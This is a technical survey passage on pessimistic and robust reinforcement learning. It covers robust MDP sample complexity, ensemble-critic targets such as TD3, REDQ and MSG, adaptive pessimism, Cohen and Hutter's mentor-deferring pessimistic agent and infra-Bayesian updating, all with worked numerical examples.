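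Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, determine how many samples any method needs when the sets limit total variation. Their assumption is weaker: under every policy and every model in the set, there is only one group of states in which the process can stay forever. They also assume a simulator and known rewards. The answer depends on the *span*, the largest difference that the starting state makes to the total reward, measured relative to the long-run average. Let $H_0$ be the span for the optimal policy in the nominal problem and $H_\sigma$ the span in the robust problem. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of samples is

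$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2}\times\begin{cases}\min\{H_0,H_\sigma\} & \text{if } \varepsilon \text{ is above } \sigma H_0,\\[2pt] \min\{H_0,H_\sigma\}+\sigma H_\sigma^2 & \text{if } \varepsilon \text{ is below } \sigma H_0.\end{cases}$$

Ordinary average-reward learning needs $SAH_0/\varepsilon^2$ samples. The threshold $\sigma H_0$ appears because the best robust average reward is at most $\sigma H_0$ below the best nominal one. If a larger loss is acceptable, the agent can ignore the uncertainty set and solve the nominal problem.

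Below the threshold, robustness can reduce or increase the number of samples needed to learn. When $\sigma = 0.1$, $H_0 = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the multiple of $SA/\varepsilon^2$ is 10 for the nominal problem. For the robust problem, it is 7.5 if $H_\sigma = 5$ and 260 if $H_\sigma = 50$.

This seems to conflict with the finding of Shi and colleagues that total-variation sets never make discounted learning harder. Part of the explanation is that Yang and colleagues allow the radius to be smaller than $\sigma$ at some states and actions. If the radius were $\sigma$ everywhere, the adversary could always move that much probability to the worst state, and the argument used for discounted values would limit $H_\sigma$ to $1/\sigma$, or 10 in this example. The extra term $\sigma H_\sigma^2$ would then be at most $H_\sigma$. A span of 50 requires a problem in which the radius is small at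 some states and actions, so that differences between states persist, and larger at others.

Earlier guarantees for the same problem grew with the square of a span at least as large as $H_\sigma$, whatever the tolerance. Yang and colleagues reach the new rate by converting the problem into a discounted one, either nominal or robust, with a suitable discount factor. If the spans are unknown, a second version of the procedure uses the data to choose the discount factor and whether the discounted problem is nominal or robust.

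All these robust learning results assume either that the agent can request a sample from any state or that the nominal process keeps returning it to the states it needs. Neither assumption may hold for an agent that learns *online*, by acting in the nominal environment without being able to choose its state. A total-variation adversary can move the agent to a state that no policy reaches in that environment, so no exploration strategy could have collected data there. An online guarantee therefore needs a further assumption, such as that the adversary can only use transitions that already occur in the nominal environment with reasonable frequency.

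## Pessimistic and mixed targets in neural networks

A robot with continuous joint angles has too many possible states for a table of values to be practical. Deep reinforcement learning therefore replaces the table with a neural network $Q_\theta(s,a)$. For each recorded transition, the agent computes a backed-up value, called the *target*, and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to bring the network's prediction closer to it. A network that estimates action values this way is called a *critic*. When actions are continuous, the agent can't compare them one by one, so a second network, the *actor*, learns to output actions to which the critic assigns high values.

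Most of these methods train several critics from different random starting weights and use the critics' disagreement as a proxy for the range of possible values, instead of defining an uncertainty set.

### Why the tabular guarantees lapse

The contraction argument assumes that the agent can set each value separately, but changing a network's parameters changes its values at many states. Suppose a critic has one parameter $w$ and gives state A the value $w$ and state B the value $2w$. A leads to B and all rewards are zero, so the true values are zero. If the data contain only the transition from A to B, each round with $\gamma = 0.9$ sets $w$ to $0.9 \times 2w = 1.8w$. The backup itself is a contraction, but the values grow without limit because raising A's value also raises B's.

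Pessimism does not prevent this divergence. If two such critics have parameters 1 and 3 and both train on the lower of their two next-state values, both parameters become 1.8, then 3.24, and keep growing. If they start at −1 and 3, both diverge downwards.

A robust value is a lower bound on the true value if the uncertainty set contains the true model. The minimum of the critics' estimates has no such guarantee, because the true value may lie outside their range. If two critics estimate 4 and 8 and the true value is 2, even the minimum is too high. Critics with the same architecture and training data can easily share an error.

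Such errors are most dangerous for actions that the data do not contain. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) proves that tabular Q-learning on a fixed dataset finds the optimal values for a modified problem in which transition probabilities match the observed frequencies and an untried action ends the episode with its initial value as the reward. With a table, a designer can therefore make untried actions unattractive by giving them low initial values, but with a network, the value of an untried action depends on how the network extrapolates from the actions in the data.

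Fujimoto and colleagues tested the consequences on a simulated one-legged robot, using an actor-critic method with a single critic. They trained two agents at the same time on the same growing dataset, but only one chose the actions. The other performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. A third agent, trained on an expert's data, also failed because it overestimated the values of actions the expert had never taken and soon preferred them. An agent that collects its own data would try those actions and correct the estimates.

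### Minimum and mixed targets

Clipped double Q-learning, which Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger introduced in 2018 as part of an algorithm called TD3, uses the lower of two critics' values:

$$y = r + \gamma\min\{Q_1(s',a'),\,Q_2(s',a')\}.$$

Training the actor to maximize a critic's value estimates favors actions that the critic overestimates, which is another source of maximization bias. A second critic may not share the same error, so using the minimum of the two estimates as the target can reduce this bias. *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2023) describes this target as standard practice.

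Batch-constrained Q-learning, the method that Fujimoto and colleagues proposed for fixed datasets, also gives some weight to the higher critic. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Space*, write out its target. With their weight renamed $\alpha$, it is

$$y = r + \gamma\max_i\Big[\alpha\min_{j=1,2} Q_j(s',a_i) + (1-\alpha)\max_{j=1,2} Q_j(s',a_i)\Big].$$

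The candidate actions $a_i$ come from a network that imitates the actions in the data, with small adjustments. The bracket has the form of a Hurwicz backup, with more weight on the minimum. If the only candidate has critic values of 4 and 8, the reward is 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is $8.2 - 3.6\alpha$:

| Pessimism weight $\alpha$ | Mixed next value | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.6 |
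| 0.75 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6.4 |
| 0 | 8 | 8.2 |

Suppose a second candidate has critic values of 5 and 5.5. The first candidate has the higher mixed value only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.71, so a high weight favours actions on which the critics agree. But an untried action with critic values of 20 and 30 would have the highest mixed value at every weight, even if it were worthless. Preventing that error requires restricting the candidates to actions like those in the data.

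Despite the similar formula, this mixture behaves differently from a Hurwicz backup over models. When the critics are stored as tables, both move towards the same target, so each update with step size $\eta$ multiplies their difference at that entry by $1-\eta$. If the agent keeps updating every entry, the difference vanishes and $\alpha$ no longer affects the target. *ADDQ* (Döring, Wille and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual convergence proof for clipped double Q-learning and related rules, which rewrites each rule as ordinary Q-learning plus a term that disappears. The critics therefore converge to the ordinary optimal values.

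Taking the minimum over critics temporarily corrects for estimation error, but it offers no lasting protection against differences between the training simulator and the real world. Neural network critics also need not converge to each other. Shao, You and colleagues (2020) observed in *GRAC* that the gap between two critics could grow dramatically during training. They suggest this may happen because TD3 trains the actor on only one of the two.

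### How many critics to minimize over

Taking the minimum over more critics makes the target more pessimistic, so the right number of critics depends on how much overestimation there is to offset. The table extends the earlier example of maximization bias to several critics. Every action is truly worth 5, and each critic's estimate has an independent error of +1 or −1. The agent takes the minimum over critics for each action and then the maximum over actions, and the table shows the average target value before discounting.

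| Critics in the minimum | One action | Ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 5.89 |
| 4 | 4.13 | 4.95 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 4.02 |

With ten actions, four critics almost remove the bias, while with one action even two critics lower the value unnecessarily.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, separate the number of critics in the ensemble from the number in the minimum. Their algorithm, REDQ, trains $N$ critics and picks a random subset of $M$ of them for each target. Leaving out a term that rewards varied actions, the target is

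$$y = r + \gamma\min_{i\in\mathcal M} Q_i(s',a'), \qquad |\mathcal M| = M.$$

The default is $N = 10$ and $M = 2$. If the critics' errors are independent and average to zero, the expected bias depends on $M$ but not on $N$, so a larger ensemble can reduce variance without adding pessimism. But critics that train on the same data and targets are unlikely to have independent errors. When errors are positively correlated, the minimum usually corrects less than the theory predicts.

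Chen and colleagues ran their detailed tests on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with five random seeds and 20 network updates per environment step. REDQ did best with $M = 2$. Taking the minimum over a full ensemble of more than three critics produced a large negative bias that built up quickly, made the critics unstable and led to poor performance. If two critics always differ by 4, the minimum lowers each next value by 2 relative to their average, and over repeated backups the total reduction grows to 18 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 198 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

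Earlier work had found that a full minimum works well on Atari games, which have few possible actions. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to negative bias, which builds up quickly when actions are continuous and high-dimensional. The table above suggests a partial explanation. An Atari target takes a maximum over all actions, while an actor-critic target evaluates one action the actor has already chosen. The actor-critic target may therefore contain less overestimation for the minimum to offset.

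The same tests show that both the average bias and its uniformity across states and actions matter. With 20 updates per step, averaging ten critics without taking a minimum worked much better than the minimum of two critics on Ant and on a simulated humanoid, and the average had a more uniform bias. Underestimating every action's value by 3 leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, but underestimating one by 1 and another by 5 can reverse it. REDQ did better still, so taking a minimum helped once the ensemble had made the bias more uniform.

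In *Double Gumbel Q-Learning* (2023), Hui, Courville and Bacon use a single critic that estimates both the value $Q$ and the spread $\sigma$ of its own errors. The target is $r + \gamma(Q + c\,\sigma)$, with a default of $c = -0.1$. If the value is 6 and the spread is 2, the target uses a next value of 5.8. Taking the minimum of two critics that estimate 4 and 8 would give 4. They report better aggregate performance over 33 control tasks than TD3 and SAC, two widely used algorithms that take the minimum of two critics.

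Their networks also normalize the activations in each layer, a form of regularization that stabilized training. The result fits the view that a well-regularized critic needs little pessimism, but it does not isolate the effect of removing the minimum, because the algorithms also differ in their loss functions. The networks had only two hidden layers of 256 units, so the result is weak evidence about large critics.

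### Shared and independent targets

In all the ensemble methods above, every critic trains on the same target. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) shows that shared pessimistic targets can raise value estimates instead of lowering them. With independent targets, each critic $i$ backs up only its own estimate, $r + \gamma Q_i(s',\pi(s'))$, and after training the agent subtracts the standard deviation of the critics' estimates from their mean.

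Their proof concerns a fixed policy and infinitely wide networks, whose training has an exact formula. Let $C$ be a matrix that describes how the network generalizes: each entry gives the change in the prediction for one next state and action when the target for one recorded transition rises by 1. The matrix $B = I + \gamma C + \gamma^2C^2 + \dots$ adds up the effects of repeated backups. The vector $\delta$ is the part of a critic's next-value predictions that still depends on its random starting weights after one round of fitting. In the long run, the two methods subtract these penalties from the average estimate:

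$$\text{independent: }\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[(B\delta)^2\big]}, \qquad \text{shared: } B\sqrt{\mathbb E[\delta^2]},$$

where squares and roots apply to each entry separately. The independent penalty can never be negative. The shared penalty can be negative if $B$ has negative entries, and subtracting a negative penalty raises the estimate.

For example, suppose the critics' predictions at two next states vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Let the first row of $B$ be $(1, -0.75)$, so lowering the value at the second state raises the value at the first. The shared penalty at the first state is $1 - 0.75\times2 = -0.5$, which increases the estimate by 0.5. The independent penalty is $\sqrt{1 + 1.5^2}$, or about 1.8.

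If the row were $(1, 0.75)$, the shared penalty would be 2.5 and the independent penalty would still be 1.8. Shared and independent targets differ in the same way as nested and static evaluation. Shared targets apply the penalty at every backup, while independent targets apply it once, after errors at different steps may have cancelled. In a table no weight is negative, so shared targets are always at least as pessimistic as independent ones. This can fail in neural networks because they may generalize with negative weights.

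Ghasemipour and colleagues tested the prediction on artificial data with linear critics. Each dataset had five episodes of five steps, with 30-dimensional states and actions and a discount factor of 0.5. They ran 1,000 simulations and excluded those in which values might diverge, as in the example with $w$ and $2w$. Shared targets gave an optimistic bonus in 221 of the remaining runs, which is at least 22%. Because the states, actions and rewards were all random noise, this percentage doesn't show how often the bonus is optimistic in real tasks.

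The MSG algorithm trains separate networks on independent targets and optimizes the policy for their mean minus their standard deviation. It matched earlier methods on standard offline benchmarks and did much better than they did on tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot must navigate a maze. Ablations confirmed that independent training mattered. Approximations that use less computation than a full ensemble did not match MSG on the harder tasks. The theorem guarantees pessimism only relative to the ensemble's average, which may be too high, so the estimates are not true lower bounds.

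### Adjusting pessimism during training

A suitable amount of pessimism for one task or stage of training may be wrong for another. *Tactical optimism and pessimism* (TOP), which Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2021, chooses it by trial and error. Bharadwaj, Lakshminarayanan and Ravindran (2023), in *Continuous Tactical Optimism and Pessimism*, explain that the agent uses two critics and a next value of

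$$\bar Q + \beta\sigma, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{(Q_1-\bar Q)^2 + (Q_2-\bar Q)^2},$$

where $\bar Q$ is their mean. The method applies this formula to each quantile of the predicted return. With critic values of 4 and 8, $\beta = 0$ gives 6 and $\beta = -1$ gives 3.17, which is below both critics and corresponds to a pessimism weight of 1.21. These were the two settings in the experiments of Bharadwaj and colleagues, so the less pessimistic option was the average and not an optimistic estimate.

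Before each episode, the agent picks $\beta$ at random, favouring settings that have worked well. Afterwards, it updates the chosen setting's weight by the change in return since the previous episode, divided by the probability of choosing that setting. The division compensates for how rarely the agent tries some settings.

This feedback is noisy because an episode's return depends on everything the networks have learned so far. If three episodes return 100, 200 and 150, the setting used in the third gets negative feedback even though its return was higher than in the first. Bharadwaj and colleagues replace the list of settings with a continuous $\beta$ that the agent changes by small random steps, guided by the same feedback. They compared average returns over five random seeds after a million steps:

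| Task | TD3 | TOP | Continuous $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,367 ± 136 | 3,695 ± 152 | 3,630 ± 120 |
| Walker2d | 4,529 ± 360 | 5,408 ± 87 | 5,672 ± 447 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,321 ± 657 | 13,076 ± 357 | 13,148 ± 438 |

The ranges are one standard deviation. TOP beat TD3 by 6% to 19%, but it also learns a distribution of returns, which TD3 does not, so adaptive pessimism may not account for the whole gain. The differences between the two adaptive methods are within the variation between seeds.

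*Generalized pessimism learning*, the method of Cetin and Celiktutan, adjusts pessimism using prediction errors instead of episode returns. It subtracts $\beta$ times the average absolute difference between pairs of critics from the critics' mean. For two critics, $\beta$ equals $\alpha - 1/2$, so $\beta = 0.5$ gives the minimum of the two. As with REDQ, a larger ensemble makes the penalty less noisy without increasing its expected size.

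The method lowers $\beta$ if the targets are on average below the critic's current predictions for recorded actions, and raises it if they are above. In the example with a reward of 1 and critic values of 4 and 8, the target is $6.4 - 3.6\beta$. If the current prediction is 5.8, the target of 4.6 from using the minimum is too low by this test. The target equals the prediction at $\beta = 1/6$, which is a pessimism weight of 2/3.

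The test assumes that predictions for recorded actions are unbiased, but the critic learns those predictions from the same targets. Once the critic fits the targets perfectly, the average error is zero whatever $\beta$ is, even if the predictions and targets are both far too high. Cetin and Celiktutan acknowledge that bias in the targets can spread to the critic but report that the method worked well from different starting values. On the humanoid task, the method reached a score of 5,000 in fewer than 100,000 steps, more than nine times faster than SAC. In ten runs of two simpler algorithms, they found that the bias varied between tasks, training stages and random seeds, which supports their case against a fixed penalty.

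A single $\beta$ for the whole problem can still be wrong in some states. Döring and colleagues give an example in which the agent goes left or right, then chooses among several actions with random rewards. Going left is better, but ordinary Q-learning may overestimate the right side if the rewards there are noisier, and double Q-learning, which uses one table to choose the action and another to evaluate it, may underestimate the left. Their algorithm mixes the two updates separately for each state and action, giving more weight to double Q-learning where the predicted returns vary more.

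Return variance is an imperfect measure of estimation error because it also includes the randomness of the returns themselves. With tabular values, this does not change the final result, since both updates converge to the same values, and Döring and colleagues prove that their mixture converges too. Their proof does not extend to the neural networks they also tested.

### Separate roles for optimism and pessimism

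An agent that collects its own data uses value estimates for both training and exploration. One pessimism weight may not suit both, since pessimism helps in training but optimism helps in exploration. Ciosek and colleagues' *Optimistic actor-critic* (2019) therefore explores using an upper confidence bound but trains with a pessimistic critic. If the critic values are 4 and 8 for one action and 5 and 5.5 for another, the agent would explore the first but favor the second in training. Bharadwaj and colleagues caution that attempts to construct valid upper bounds with neural networks have had limited success.

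Optimism and pessimism can also apply to different sources of uncertainty. In 2021 Curi, Bogunovic and Krause proposed *RH-UCRL*, in which the agent is optimistic about what it can still learn about the environment and pessimistic about an adversary that interferes with its actions. Suppose Risky's success probability $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.8, and an adversary can always lower it by 0.1. Risky is then worth $9(p-0.1)$, which is between 2.7 and 6.3, compared with 5 for Safe. An agent that is pessimistic about both never tries Risky, so it never learns whether $p$ is high. An agent that is optimistic only about $p$ tries Risky. If it learns that $p$ is 0.6, it switches to Safe, because Risky is worth only 4.5.

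Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, extend this method to problems with a safety constraint. Their algorithm learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state and both players' actions, with a confidence band around each prediction. Let $J^{o}(\pi,\bar\pi)$ and $J^{p}(\pi,\bar\pi)$ be the highest and lowest returns within the band when the agent follows $\pi$ and the adversary follows $\bar\pi$. Without the constraint, the algorithm chooses

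$$\pi_t \in \arg\max_\pi\min_{\bar\pi} J^{o}(\pi,\bar\pi), \qquad \bar\pi_t \in \arg\min_{\bar\pi} J^{p}(\pi_t,\bar\pi).$$

(Their abstract describes optimism over both players' policies, but the algorithm uses the pessimistic estimate to choose the adversary's.)

If the true dynamics lie within the band, the best possible worst-case return is at most $J^o(\pi_t,\bar\pi_t)$, and the worst-case return of $\pi_t$ is at least $J^p(\pi_t,\bar\pi_t)$. The agent's loss in each episode is therefore at most the difference between these two estimates, and this difference shrinks as the model improves. An agent that is pessimistic about the model would lack this guarantee, because it might never collect the data needed to narrow the band.

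The constraint complicates this because the adversary that reduces reward most may not be the most dangerous. For instance, a driver who delays an autonomous car need not be the one most likely to hit it. Ganguly and colleagues subtract a large penalty whenever the safety score falls below its threshold. They prove that, under smoothness and calibration assumptions, the average loss per episode and the average constraint violation approach zero. The stated constraint requires safety against every adversary, but the violation bound covers only those the algorithm selects during training. Both bounds also grow exponentially with episode length, so a growth factor of 2 per step would multiply them by about a million over 20 steps.

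The experiments used ensembles of neural networks, for which the calibration assumption may not hold. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the new algorithm came close to the maximum reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes and kept its cost below the limit of 30. RH-UCRL earned slightly less reward and persistently exceeded the cost limit after about 1,000 episodes. When the task was to keep a pendulum upright, RH-UCRL earned more reward than the new algorithm but stayed in the unsafe range. Since RH-UCRL has no information about the constraint, these results mainly show that the penalty works. Ganguly and colleagues did not test whether separating optimism from pessimism does better than a single mixed target.

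## Worst-case agents over general classes of environments

Most of the methods so far start from a list of states and assume that the current state is enough to predict what comes next. In a complicated world, an agent may never meet the same situation twice, and the rules may change over time. The agent can instead reason about whole environments, each described by a *world-model* that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history so far and the agent's next action. The agent then plans over possible histories.

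### An agent that keeps only its most probable models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealized agent of this kind. It starts with a prior over a countable list of world-models, and it has a mentor, such as a human, who will choose an action on request. At every time step the agent

1. updates the probability of each world-model by Bayes' rule,
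2. keeps the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds a fraction $\beta$,
3. finds the policy with the highest worst-case value among the models it kept, and
4. either follows that policy or lets the mentor act.

Values here are expected discounted rewards multiplied by $1-\gamma$, so they lie between 0 and 1. Unlike the Hurwicz weight $\alpha$, the parameter $\beta$ only determines how many models the agent considers. The agent always uses the pure worst case over those models.

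For the fourth step, the agent also keeps a probability distribution over the policies the mentor might be following. It draws one world-model and one mentor policy from its current beliefs and computes the value $X$ of that policy in that world-model. The agent defers to the mentor if $X > Y + Z$ or if $Y = 0$, where $Y$ is the worst-case value from the third step and $Z$ is a random positive number, for instance uniform between 0 and 2. It therefore defers more often when the mentor might do much better.

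Suppose the agent can take a familiar action or a new one at each step, and has three models:

| Model | Probability | Reward per step, Familiar | Reward per step, New |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0, then 0 forever |

With $\beta = 0.5$ the agent keeps only A and chooses New. With $\beta = 0.8$ it keeps A and B and still chooses New, which is worth at least 0.6 in both. With $\beta = 0.95$ it keeps all three, and the worst-case value of New is 0, so the agent chooses Familiar. An ordinary Bayesian agent would choose New, whose average value is 0.72.

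At $\beta = 0.95$, only the mentor can get the agent to try New. Suppose the agent thinks the mentor is equally likely to take New every time or Familiar every time. With probability 0.3, it draws model A and a mentor who takes New. Then $X - Y = 0.4$, and $Z$ is smaller than this with probability 0.2, which gives a 6% chance of deferring. Adding the corresponding chance for model B brings the total to 6.75% at each step. If the mentor then takes New and receives 0.9, only model A remains possible, and the agent takes New from then on. If the mentor takes Familiar, the agent concludes that the mentor never takes New, stops deferring, and stays with Familiar forever, although it still gives New a 90% chance of being better.

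### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, any amount by which the agent's policy underperforms the mentor's approaches zero, and so does the probability of deferring. They assume that the true environment is among the world-models, that the mentor's policy is among the mentor-models, and that every actual reward exceeds some fixed positive number. The last assumption ensures that $Y = 0$ occurs only finitely often.

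The proof works by contradiction. If the mentor's policy kept looking better under some pair of models that remained plausible, the agent would keep asking the mentor. It would then observe the results of the mentor's policy, and the models it keeps would come to predict those results correctly. The policy's worst-case value would approach its true value, so an agent that maximizes worst-case value would choose a policy at least as good.

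The theorem sets no deadline for the agent to match the mentor, and it compares the two policies from the agent's current situation. After irreversible damage, the agent only has to do as well as the mentor could from there. Traps make stronger results hard to obtain. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes two environments in which one first move leads permanently to heaven and the other to hell, with the moves swapped between the environments. No policy can have low regret in both. If the pessimistic agent keeps both models and hell gives zero reward, each move has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent defers, which lets it avoid guessing only because the mentor may know which move is right.

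### Avoiding unprecedented events

The safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that a program could detect from the history and the next action. As $\beta$ approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent is never the first to cause $E$, though the mentor may still cause it. The designers don't need to know how to describe $E$. However, the list of models must contain every environment computable within certain limits of time and memory, including the true one, and a program must be able to detect $E$ within slightly tighter limits.

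These conditions guarantee that the list contains both the true environment $\mu$ and a copy, $\mu_E$, that behaves identically until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. In the example, C is such a copy of A, with $E$ being the first use of New. The two models make the same predictions before $E$, so the ratio $c_E$ of their probabilities stays constant until then. As long as the probability of $\mu_E$ exceeds $1-\beta$, the agent must keep it. Any plan that causes $E$ immediately then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses another plan or, if every plan scores 0, defers.

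The argument fails only if misleading observations make the true model look too improbable. Cohen and Hutter bound the probability of success by

$$\Pr(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ first}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true environment. The denominator is the prior probability of $\mu_E$. If A is true in the example, it equals 0.1, so $\beta = 0.95$ guarantees only 50%, and a 99% guarantee requires $\beta = 0.999$.

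For a rich list of models, $w(\mu)$ may be tiny. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone for a long initial period, after which the probability of $\mu$ might be quite large. But $c_E$ stays fixed however much the agent observes. Suppose the prior halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its program, and detecting $E$ takes 30 extra bits. Then $c_E$ is about one in a billion, and even an agent almost sure of $\mu$ would need $1-\beta$ to be about one in 100 billion for a 99% guarantee. Designers also can't calculate the required $\beta$ unless they can describe $E$.

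A corollary is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take. It can still behave differently from the mentor. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives a reward of 1/2. For any $\beta$, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, and an observer eventually becomes 99% certain that the choices are not fair coin flips.

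That outcome is an unprecedented event, and a mentor acting alone would probably never cause it. If the event meets the complexity conditions, the safety theorem implies that, for $\beta$ near 1, the mentor almost always takes the final step that convinces the observer. The agent can create a situation in which an ordinary action by the mentor causes the event. A designer therefore has to trust the mentor in situations the agent has created, as well as in familiar ones.

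The agent is also intractable. In an appendix, Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that examines every history up to a horizon. Even if there are only four combinations of action, observation and reward, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a tolerance of 0.01 the horizon is 44 steps, and the algorithm examines about $3\times10^{26}$ histories.

The algorithm also uses nested evaluation, whereas the paper defines its agent with static evaluation. In the earlier example of two models that swap the destinations of two actions, a deterministic policy can guarantee a value of 3.84 by learning from its first move, but the algorithm computes a value of 0 and would defer to the mentor. The safety argument still holds because nested minima are never higher than static ones, but the proof about matching the mentor does not cover the algorithm.

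### An update that keeps to the plan

*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, starts from the problem that the true environment may not be in any set of hypotheses the agent can handle. Kosoy argues in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that an agent is more complex than any of its hypotheses because it has to compute with all of them, and that a world containing the agent is therefore too complex to be one of them.

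An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of environments, which can be precise about some things and leave others open. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities may describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but it can do no better than a set of probabilities for the people around it. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected value over the set of environments. If it has a prior over several such hypotheses, it maximizes the prior-weighted average of their worst-case values.

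Updating is the difficult part. Suppose an agent has two models, L and M. A light turns red or green, and if it is red, the agent chooses between a sure payment and a bet.

| Model | Chance of red | Payoff after green | Sure, after red | Bet, after red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| M | 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 9 |

Before the agent sees the light, a plan to take the sure payment is worth 6 under L and 2.5 under M. A plan to bet is worth 4.5 under L and 3.75 under M, so the maximin choice is to bet. If the light turns out to be red, and the agent conditions each model on this and takes the worst case again, the bet is worth 1 and the sure payment 4, so the agent abandons its plan to bet. Cohen and Hutter's agent would do the same with equal priors and $\beta = 0.9$.

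The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping two numbers for each model. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the value of a payoff $f$ under a model as $\lambda\,\mathbb E[f] + b$, with $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 0$ at the start. After an observation $o$, the update is

$$\lambda \;\to\; \lambda\,P(o), \qquad b \;\to\; b + \lambda\sum_{o'\ne o}P(o')\,V(o'),$$

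where $V(o')$ is the value the agent would have obtained after seeing $o'$ instead. The scale $\lambda$ records how strongly the model predicted the observation, and the offset $b$ carries the value of the branches that did not happen.

After red, L has a scale of 0.5 and an offset of $0.5\times8 = 4$, and M has a scale of 0.25 and an offset of $0.75\times2 = 1.5$. The sure payment scores $4 + 0.5\times4 = 6$ under L and $1.5 + 0.25\times4 = 2.5$ under M, and the bet scores 4.5 and 3.75. These are the original plan values, so the agent still bets. This consistency holds for any set of models, rectangular or not, because each updated score equals the value of the whole plan from the start. A final rescaling makes the score of a constant payoff equal to the payoff itself. The sure payment then scores 4 and the bet 9, which are their values under M alone.

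The drawback of this consistency is that the agent receives 1 instead of 4 if L is true, because of what might have happened after a green light. Someone who cares only about the remaining possibilities will find that hard to accept. But an agent that reconsiders after red has a worst-case value of 2.5 at the start, compared with 3.75 for one that keeps to its plan. The update also requires more information than Bayes' rule, since it depends on the payoffs and on what the agent would have done in the other branches. Gilboa and Schmeidler had described an equivalent rule in terms of preferences in 1993.

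Aryal and colleagues implemented the update for problems with finitely many outcomes and no states. Because the update is linear, it never adds corners to the set, so the program only stores and updates the existing ones. The agent had lower worst-case regret than classical learners in an environment with unknown probabilities, as expected for an agent that optimizes for the worst case. It also chose the better option in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a box according to what it expects the agent to do. Neither test involved planning over many steps.

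### Regret bounds when nature can keep changing

Appel and Kosoy study how fast an agent can learn which hypothesis holds. In each round the agent picks an action and sees an outcome. A hypothesis assigns each action a convex set of outcome distributions, and nature may choose a new distribution from that set every round, based on the past. They define regret as the shortfall from the hypothesis's maximin value, summed over all rounds. They avoid the more common definition, which compares the agent with the best action in hindsight, because in some robust decision problems that regret must grow exponentially with episode length.

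An agent must learn to have low regret against several hypotheses at once. In the Safe and Risky problem, suppose that under one hypothesis Risky's success probability never falls below 0.4, and under another it never falls below 0.6. Their maximin values are 5 and 5.4. If the probability stays at 0.6 or above, both hypotheses are true, and an agent with low regret against both must earn about 5.4 per round in the long run. An agent that always took Safe would earn 0.4 less per round than the stronger hypothesis's maximin value.

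For problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of about $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, compared with $H^2(SAT^2)^{1/3}$ in earlier work. The new bound grows more slowly with $T$ but faster with $S$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is lower once $T$ exceeds $S^7A/H^6$. With two actions and ten steps, this threshold is 20 episodes for 10 states and 200 million for 100 states.

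Appel and Kosoy also cover robust linear bandits, which are repeated single decisions with a linear structure. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gave an earlier algorithm for these with upper and lower regret bounds. Appel and Kosoy keep the $\sqrt T$ growth rate and reduce the dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis class from quadratic to linear.

Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time method can achieve $\sqrt T$ regret in the problem with states. Each episode starts afresh, so the bounds do not cover an agent that can permanently ruin its future.

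### Paralysis, missing models and the mentor

A worst-case agent that considers a broad enough class of environments can find one in which any new action leads to disaster. It may then refuse to act, and if it never tries an action, it will never learn that the action was safe. Cohen and Hutter themselves cite Gaskett's finding that extreme pessimism did more harm than good in experiments.

Their safety theorem makes the problem worse because it applies to every unprecedented event, good or bad. A model in which the first use of a new vaccine ends all reward deters the agent just as much as a model in which the first use of a new weapon does so. The mentor reduces the problem by demonstrating new actions, but the agent may never take an action that the mentor never tries.

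Cohen and Hutter answer informally that the agent should still outperform many human mentors. They argue that people often overlook patterns that their own observations make 99% likely to be real, and that a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit them. This argument is plausible at $\beta = 0.99$, but the safety theorem may require a far higher value. With the tolerance of one in 100 billion calculated above, the agent would ignore any pattern that left a larger probability of disaster. Cohen and Hutter have not shown that any single $\beta$ gives both a useful safety guarantee and performance well above the mentor's.

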